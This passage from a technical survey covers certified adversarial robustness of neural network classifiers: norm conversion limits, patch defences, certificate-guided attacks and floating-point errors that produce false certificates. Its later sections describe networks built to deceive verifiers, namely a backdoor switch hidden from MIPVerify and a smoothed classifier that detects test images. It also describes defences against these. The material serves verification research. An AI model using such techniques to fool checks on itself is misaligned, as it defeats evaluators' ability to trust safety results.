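A certificate in one norm covers only part of a ball in another. The ℓp norm raises the size of each change to the power p, adds the results and takes the pth root. The ℓ2 norm is the case p = 2, and the ℓ∞ norm is the limit as p grows. Cullen and colleagues give the general conversion for inputs with d numbers. If q is larger than p, an ℓp certificate of radius r covers ℓq changes up to

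r · d^(1/q − 1/p).

A certificate of radius r in the ℓp norm also holds at radius r in the ℓq norm if q is smaller than p. Converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, however, divides the radius by √d, where d is the number of input values. This is how 36/255 became 0.65/255 on CIFAR-10 earlier. An attacker who changes every colour value by one brightness step, or 1/255, exceeds that ℓ∞ radius.

The loss grows with image size:

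| Images | Numbers per image | ℓ∞ radius covered by an ℓ2 radius of 1 | ℓ2 radius needed to cover 8/255 in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 9.1/255 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 4.6/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.66/255 | 12.2 |

Even when all 100,000 noisy copies of an input get the same label, randomized smoothing certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Certifying a radius of 12.2 on ImageNet would therefore require a σ of about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

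Other kinds of noise do not solve this problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is above 2, where d is the input dimension. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) gives a similar limit for every smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct vote. Methods that work directly in the ℓ∞ norm, such as IBP and SortNet, are not subject to these limits.

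When a model has fewer inputs, changing each of them slightly adds up to a smaller ℓ2 change, but the total can still exceed the certified radius. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15. An attack that changes each relevant traffic feature by up to 0.05 can have an ℓ2 size of 0.19 to 0.26, so the certificates do not fully cover it.

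A network trained for certified robustness in one norm may also have almost none in another. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, compared CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A network trained for ℓ∞ had 6.0% certified robustness in ℓ2, and one trained for ℓ2 had 0% in ℓ∞. Neither ball contains the other, so a proof for one does not cover the other. The 0% means that the certifier did not prove any image robust, though some may still be.

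Jiang and colleagues reduced the problem by training on the worst-case losses for both norms. This increased the share of CIFAR-10 images that they could certify in both norms at once by up to 25.8 percentage points. An operator who does not know which norm an attacker will use needs this combined figure, because images certified in one norm may not be certified in the other.

### Rotations, patches and edits to text

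Some changes that hardly matter to a person are large in every ℓp norm. If a handwritten "1" is a white bar two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall on a black background, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels white and 20 black. This change has an ℓ∞ size of 1, the largest possible, and an ℓ2 size of √40, or about 6.3. GloRo networks certified digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, so their certificates would not cover the shift.

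Certifiers can handle such changes if a few parameters can describe them. For example, the rotations of an image by up to ten degrees do not form a norm ball, but a certifier can bound the network's scores over that interval of angles. Researchers have certified networks in this way against rotation, translation, scaling, shearing and changes in brightness or contrast. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, training for several norms also raised certified robustness on CIFAR-10, by at most 6.8 points for these transformations and 16 points for patches.

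A *patch attack* changes every pixel in one square by any amount, like a sticker on a road sign. Masking defences cover different parts of the image in turn, so that wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it. If the network classifies the original image correctly under every pair of masks, a recovery procedure can still find the correct class after someone adds a patch.

This certificate applies to the clean image, which a deployed system may never receive. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the older masking defences cannot certify any patched image whose predicted class has changed, if the clean version was certifiable. Masking the patch restores the original class, which differs from the prediction for the unmasked image, so the check fails. MRCert uses combinations of up to four masks to distinguish clean images from patched ones, and applies a different test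 to each. Its certified accuracy on patched ImageNet images is 35.1% for 16-pixel patches, whereas PatchCURE, the leading earlier defence, fails completely. The proof assumes that each input contains at most one patch.

Xie and Alanwar certify text classifiers against synonym substitution. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. Their method draws a box around the lists for a word and up to eight similar words, then passes the boxes through the network with IBP. For a 20-word message, the certificate covers every combination of these substitutions, up to 9²⁰ (about 10¹⁹), but not inserting, deleting or reordering words.

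*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers different types of input change with one certificate. The certificate guarantees that an input flagged as unsafe will stay flagged under those changes, which is the direction that matters for a filter. An attacker could still start with an unsafe input that the filter misses.

No certificate covers every change that preserves an input's meaning, because nobody has precisely defined which changes do. A second neural network could check whether two images have the same meaning, but Mangal and colleagues point out that an attacker might fool both networks at once.

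### Does a certificate show that nobody attacked the input?

Two theorems seem to conflict on whether a certificate rules out an attack on the input. Mangal and colleagues prove that if a system with an inference-time certifier returns a class for x, then x "is not an adversarial example". Cullen and colleagues state that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input.

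The theorems differ in their assumptions about how far an attacker can move the input and in their definitions of "adversarial". Four cases from the toy network, each checked at ε = 0.2 in the ℓ2 norm, show these differences. The correct label for every original input is A.

| Case | Original | Received | Distance | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0 | A |
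| Attack without effect | (1, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.1 | A |
| Attack on an input that the network already misclassified | (0.4, 0) | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | B |
| Attack beyond ε | (1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.79 | B |

Mangal and colleagues assume that the attacker moves the input by at most ε, so their theorem covers every case except the last. They call an input adversarial only if the network classifies it differently from the original. By this definition, the received input in the third case is not adversarial, although the attacker turned an abstention into a wrong answer.

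Cullen and colleagues assume no limit on the attacker. They consider four cases, according to whether someone has manipulated the input and whether the predicted class is correct. Certification succeeds in all four, so a valid certificate does not show that the input is unaltered or that the prediction is correct.

Both theorems hold under their assumptions. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction does not change if the attacker is known to stay within ε in the certified norm. Mangal and colleagues do not claim that the prediction is right.

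Researchers still disagree about which result an operator can use. Mangal and colleagues hold that only a successful check gives a guarantee. Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable, actionable information is the absence of a certificate. The first view is more convincing when something limits the attacker to small changes, but often nothing does. Someone who uploads an image can change any pixel by any amount, and the limit the certificate assumes is only a guess about how much alteration would attract attention. But a missing certificate is also weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary inputs often fail the check and the attacks by Ghiasi and colleagues were designed to pass it.

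### Published radii can help an attacker

Certificates can also make attacks more efficient. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses certified radii to guide its search. No adversarial example lies within the certified radius of the original input, so the attack can skip that region. Once the attack finds a misclassified input, the radius there shows how far it can move back towards the original while keeping the wrong class.

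They compared this attack with PGD and other standard attacks on smoothed classifiers. The table gives each attack's success rate and the median ℓ2 size of its successful changes:

| Dataset | σ | Guided by certificates | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.5 | 90%, size 2.02 | 91%, size 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91%, size 0.83 | 92%, size 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96%, size 1.26 | 99%, size 1.46 |
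| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63%, size 1.14 | 82%, size 2.05 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52%, size 1.43 | 91%, size 3.42 |

On digits and CIFAR-10, the guided attack needed changes 7% to 14% smaller than PGD's, with similar success rates. On ImageNet the difference was much larger but less reliable, because the guided attack failed more often and its median may reflect easier images. The guided attack was also faster, taking about 4 seconds per ImageNet image at σ = 0.5, compared with 51 for PGD. A smaller test on digits suggests that certificates from IBP can help attackers too.

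None of these attacks broke a certificate. Every successful change was larger than the certified radius, typically by 56% on CIFAR-10.

Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping both the radii and the vote shares confidential, since anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate the radius. Their experiments do not show how much this would help, because the attacker in them could calculate gradients through the model, and someone with that access can usually run the certifier too. Secrecy matters more against outsiders who can only submit queries, but Cullen and colleagues left its effectiveness to future work.

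The advice also conflicts with some uses of certification. ACES, which combines a certified network with an ordinary one, has to show users which answers have a guarantee. It could report only whether the radius is at least ε, but an attacker can still learn from that report, or from any abstention, by submitting slightly different inputs to find where the result changes.

### False security or partial protection

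Cullen and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that certification may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". Words such as "certified" and "guaranteed" suggest protection against attacks in general, and an operator who believes this may neglect other precautions. The technical criticism is sound, since spoofed certificates and changes of norm are real gaps. The claim about operators is less certain, because the paper presents no study of operators who became careless after relying on certificates.

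Mangal and colleagues defend the use of norm balls by arguing that robustness within them is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They acknowledge that real attackers need not respect a norm limit. But an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a classifier that fails under small changes is unsafe whether or not the attacker is limited to them. They also regard methods for norm balls as the foundation for certifying other changes, such as rotations within an interval of angles.

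Another reply is that partial protection is better than none. Cullen and colleagues accept that an incomplete guarantee can improve security, but they think the benefit may be lost if people mistake it for a complete one. Their concern supports describing certificates accurately and keeping other defences, but it does not count against using certificates. The benefit is also measurable, since an attacker who wants a certified wrong answer has to move a certified input by at least R + r.

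An accurate description of a passed ℓ2 check at 0.14 for an image classifier would be, "If someone changed this image by no more than 0.14 in ℓ2 distance, the change did not affect the answer." A label such as "verified" or "safe from attack" would imply much more than the proof supports.

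## Checking that the certifier itself is correct

A certificate can be false even if the theorem behind it is true. The theorems in this field assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round most results. The certifier's code may also contain a bug, or the operator may run a slightly different network from the one the certifier analysed.

### How rounding produces a false certificate

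Computers usually store real numbers in *floating point*, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, which is common for neural networks, keeps about seven decimal digits, and double precision keeps about sixteen.

Suppose a computer keeps only three digits, and the lowest margin in a perturbation ball is

100 − (100 + 0.4) + 0.3 = −0.1.

The certifier adds 100 and 0.4 and rounds the sum to 100. It then calculates 100 − 100 + 0.3 = 0.3, which is positive, and issues a certificate. But some input in the ball has a margin of −0.1, so the network gives it a different class.

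With seven or sixteen digits, the errors are usually tiny. They matter when large numbers cancel, as in this example, or when the bound on the margin is very close to zero, as it is at the end of a binary search for the largest certified radius.

The order of the operations also affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 − 100 gives 0, but 100 − 100 + 0.4 gives 0.4. A certifier and a network can therefore produce different results even if they use the same weights and number format.

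### False certificates for ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete certifier that relies on a mixed-integer solver. They trained two small image classifiers and picked 32 certified test images for each. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then searched the perturbation ball for an image that the network would classify differently. They repeated the search for five standard implementations of the network's convolutions, which use the same weights but do the arithmetic differently. The searches succeeded in 82 of 320 cases:

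| Implementation | Digits (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than other convolution algorithms but makes larger rounding errors, so whether a certificate is true can depend on the software library that runs the network.

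CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are looser than MIPVerify's. Looser bounds can absorb small rounding errors, but not reliably. Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN issued a false certificate.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found false certificates for unaltered test images. They measured the size of each adversarial change both with ordinary floating-point arithmetic and with a stricter method that uses a guaranteed upper bound on the size. The stricter method is needed because ordinary arithmetic can round the size down, so a change that seems to be inside the certified radius may be just outside it.

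| Classifier | Certifier | Attack success, ordinary measure | Attack success, strict measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, random weights | Exact formula | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear, pairs of digits | Exact formula | up to 23.2% | up to 0.16% |
| Digits 0 and 1, one hidden unit | β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| All ten digits, 100 hidden units | Mixed-integer solver | 15.8% | not tested |

With exact arithmetic, every figure would be zero. For the two neural network results, Jin and colleagues took each image, found a nearby image with a different class, and ran the certifier on a ball that just reached it. This tests the certifier at the radius where an error is most likely. At a fixed ε, few images would be so close to the limit, so 2.6% and 15.8% are not the rates of false certificates in normal use.

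### Networks designed to deceive a certifier

Rounding errors can be much more serious if the network's designer exploits them. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built small networks in which one unit computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1. If the certifier's solver adds the 1 earlier, it disappears in rounding and the result is 0. The unit works as a switch that is on in the real network but off in the certifier's calculation. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for all 8,500 combinations of settings they tried, with each of three solvers.

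They then added such a switch to a digit classifier as a backdoor. When one corner pixel rises above 0.05, the classifier replaces its prediction with the next digit. Attackers with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 could cause an error on 100% of test images, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same figure as for the original classifier.

The theorem behind randomized smoothing relies on overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs, which makes votes at one input also evidence about the other. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) showed that rounding can remove this overlap, because the last digits of a noisy number can reveal which number it came from.

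In their simplest example, the input is a single number. The base classifier subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result is exactly the number it received. In exact arithmetic, it would always return class 1. In floating point, it does so for practically all noisy copies of 210/255 but only 46% of noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the standard procedure certifies a radius of about 1.9 around 210/255. The input 0 is within that radius, at a distance of 0.82, but gets a different class.

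The effect is stronger for images because they contain many numbers. Voráček and Hein estimate that a typical CIFAR-10 image can be changed by at most 2/255 in each value so that a noisy copy of the original has at most a two-in-ten-million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the changed image. A sample of 100,000 noisy copies of one image may then contain no information about the other. They used this to construct a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, grouped into two classes, even though every one of these images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

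The classifier gets false certificates by detecting the images likely to be used to test it. Voráček and Hein compare the risk to the diesel scandal, in which car manufacturers' software detected laboratory tests. A dishonest supplier could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network to make a product that gets false certificates on a known test set and behaves normally on other images. An evaluator can guard against this by keeping the test images secret.

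### When the deployed network is not the one verified

Developers often change a network after testing it. They may *quantise* it (store its weights with fewer digits to save memory) or move it to different hardware. Such changes may invalidate a certificate even when they hardly affect accuracy.

The toy network has a true ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 at (1, 0.5), so a complete certifier can prove robustness there at ε = 0.45. Suppose the developer then rounds the first layer's weights to multiples of 0.3, which changes them from 1 and −1 to 0.9 and −0.9. The prediction at (1, 0.5) is still A, with a margin of 0.8. But at (0.55, 0.5), which is 0.45 away, the score is now

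0.9 · 1.05 + 0.9 · 0.05 − 1 = −0.01,

so the quantised network predicts B. The certificate is still true for the original network, but nobody is using that network any more.

The solution is to certify the network after quantising it. Certifying the same stored weights is not always enough, because the order of additions can vary between machines and even between runs on one machine. Zombori and colleagues point out that a parallel processor can add a list of numbers in an enormous number of orders. A certifier that covers rounding in the network must either allow for all these orders or assume a particular one. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound certifiers state which implementations of the network their results cover.

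Quantised networks can also avoid the problem. If a network uses only whole numbers that are small enough for the computer to store exactly, addition gives the same result in any order, and the certifier can reproduce the network's arithmetic exactly. But researchers have studied robust training and certification much less for these networks than for ordinary ones.

### Protecting certificates against rounding

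A certifier can account for its rounding errors through outward rounding, which stores two numbers for each result, one rounded down and one rounded up. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 lies between 100 and 101. Subtracting this range from 100 and adding 0.3 gives a range from −0.7 to 0.3. The lower end is negative, so the certifier correctly issues no certificate. When Jin and colleagues applied outward rounding to linear classifiers with random weights, their attack's success rate fell to zero under both measures.

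Outward rounding takes more computation and loosens the bounds. It covers rounding in the network itself only if the certifier accounts for how the network does its arithmetic, so switching to the Winograd algorithm or a less precise number format can invalidate the certificates. Developers of several leading certifiers have prioritized speed. Ladner and colleagues list PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 verification competition, as sound for floating-point arithmetic on a CPU.

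A simpler precaution is to certify a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999. This takes almost no extra work, but Jia and Rinard warn that it is not sound in general, as do Jin and colleagues. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose computed radius was too large by up to about 1,000, although the radius itself was more than 10¹⁶, so a margin of one part in a billion would have covered the error. The backdoored digit classifier is a better argument against relying on safety margins. MIPVerify missed its backdoor at a radius of 0.1, so even a claim of 0.06 would have been false. A safety margin is therefore reasonable protection against accidental errors but not against a dishonest supplier.

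Zombori and colleagues propose defending against their own attack by adding tiny random changes to all the weights before certification. With changes of up to one part in a billion, the digit classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The changes permanently disabled the backdoor in about half of the altered copies. In a copy where it still worked, MIPVerify revealed it on 98.3% of test images. An evaluator can approve the altered copy instead of the original, so that a copy with a disabled backdoor is safe to use. The defence works because the attack needs two huge weights to cancel exactly, which other attacks might not need.

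For randomized smoothing, Voráček and Hein round each noisy image to the brightness steps of an ordinary image file before the network receives it. Their procedure draws the rounded, whole-number values directly, using probabilities calculated with high precision, so it never adds floating-point noise to the image. In the example with one input number, the certified radius drops to 0.6, which no longer reaches the input with a different class. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points in their test of 500 images. This suggests, but does not prove, that ordinary networks do not exploit the last digits.

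The time per image depends on whether the certifier reuses the same random noise:

| Dataset and noisy copies | Standard smoothing | Sound, reused noise | Sound, new noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Reusing noise is acceptable on a fixed test set, where each certificate still has an error probability of at most α. It is riskier in deployment, because an attacker who submits many queries could search for an input on which the reused noise gives a misleading vote. An operator should therefore plan for the times in the last column, unless faster software for drawing the noise becomes available.

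### Programming errors

A certifier can also be wrong because its code does not do what the theorem requires. For example, a common way to estimate a layer's spectral norm is to apply the layer to a vector repeatedly and measure how much the vector grows. This measurement cannot exceed the true norm, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Suppose a layer stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1.9, and the algorithm starts halfway between them. Its first estimate is 1.95, so a margin of 1 gives a radius of 0.513 instead of 0.5. More steps reduce the error, but a sound certifier needs an upper bound on the norm.

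A certifier can also prove the wrong property. Until 2026, the verification competition VNN-COMP described properties in a format without a precisely defined syntax, and each team wrote its own program to read it. Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what these programs accepted. The new version of the format has a formal grammar and comes with shared software for reading it.

Errors in a certifier are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer to most hard queries. Unlike a counterexample, a claim of robustness usually comes without evidence that others can check. If a certifier wrongly reports robustness and no other tool finds a counterexample, the error goes unnoticed.

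*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests certifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. The networks were trained to misclassify certain chosen inputs but to be robust almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks would not find the planted inputs. A certifier that reports robustness for a region containing one of these inputs must contain an error. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, and revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three well-known certifiers. The α,β-CROWN team later contributed a version with 60 queries to VNN-COMP.

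The competition's networks built from logic puzzles serve a similar purpose, because the organisers know which half of the puzzles have a solution. A perfect score on them is good evidence that a tool handles these small networks correctly, but little evidence that it handles other kinds of layers correctly.

### Penalties in the verification competition

VNN-COMP penalizes a wrong answer 15 times as much as it rewards a correct one, but this discourages guessing only if wrong answers are likely to be detected. A tool that reports robustness without proof gains points on average as long as the chance of being caught in a wrong answer is below one in 16. One entrant in 2026, SobolBox, reported some properties as proved when it had only searched for violations. Its developer openly describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

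When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. Rounding complicates this check. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for counterexamples. The input must lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organisers run the network on a CPU with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample counts as correct and refutes any tool's claim of a proof. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives its points, but other tools do not lose any. Ladner and colleagues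 acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on details of the network's arithmetic.

### Proofs that another program can check

A certifier can also output its proof so that a separate program can check it. Finding a proof often requires a long search with complicated software, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. In the earlier branch-and-bound proof for the toy network at (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.3, the certifier had to find the multiplier β = 1 for the case where x1 − x2 is at most 0. The checker then only has to add up the terms and confirm that the result, 2x1 − 1, is at least 0.4 throughout the ball. It also has to check the other case and confirm that the two cases cover the whole ball. It can do all this with exact fractions. If a bug or a rounding error had led the certifier to a useless multiplier, the check would have failed, preventing a false certificate.

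Users then have to trust only the proof checker, which can be short. But a proof with millions of cases takes a lot of storage and a long time to check with exact fractions. The proof also covers only a network that computes exactly, so the developer still has to account for rounding in the deployed network.

If the certifier is short, its developers can instead prove that the code is correct. This is most realistic for Lipschitz certifiers, which do little more per input than divide a margin by a constant. They are also less sensitive to rounding than most certifiers. Voráček and Hein expect rounding errors of around 10⁻⁸ per layer in single precision, and a network with a small Lipschitz constant will not magnify these much.

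Machine-checked theorems, such as the Lean proofs for Dual Randomized Smoothing, rule out mistakes in the mathematics but not, by themselves, in the program. A computer-checked proof about exact Gaussian noise would not have prevented the false smoothing certificates described above, because they did not come from an error in the theorem.

### How much each fault matters

In training, an incorrect bound can lead to worse weights but, as explained earlier, not to false certificates for the finished network.

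In testing, rare accidental errors hardly matter. If ten of 10,000 test images have false certificates, certified accuracy is too high by at most 0.1 percentage points, much less than the sampling uncertainty. A bug that affects one type of layer, or a dishonest supplier, could distort the result far more. Running a second, independently written certifier on some of the images can reveal such a bug. For networks from an untrusted supplier, the evaluator should also use secret test images and slightly alter the weights.

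In deployment, an attacker can search for the rare inputs on which the certifier fails. An ordinary rounding error helps the attacker only if the original input lies almost exactly on a class boundary, which is roughly the same as increasing ε slightly. A programming error can affect a much larger region and may recur every time the attacker submits the same input. If smoothing is implemented correctly and uses new noise for each attempt, the chance of a false certificate is at most α per attempt.

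Operators can reduce these risks by certifying the exact weights they deploy, on the same hardware and with the same software. After any update to the network, its libraries or its number format, they should rerun the certifier and a set of attacks on the test images. A successful attack inside a certified ball proves that there is a fault in the certifier or the deployed network, though it may not be clear which.
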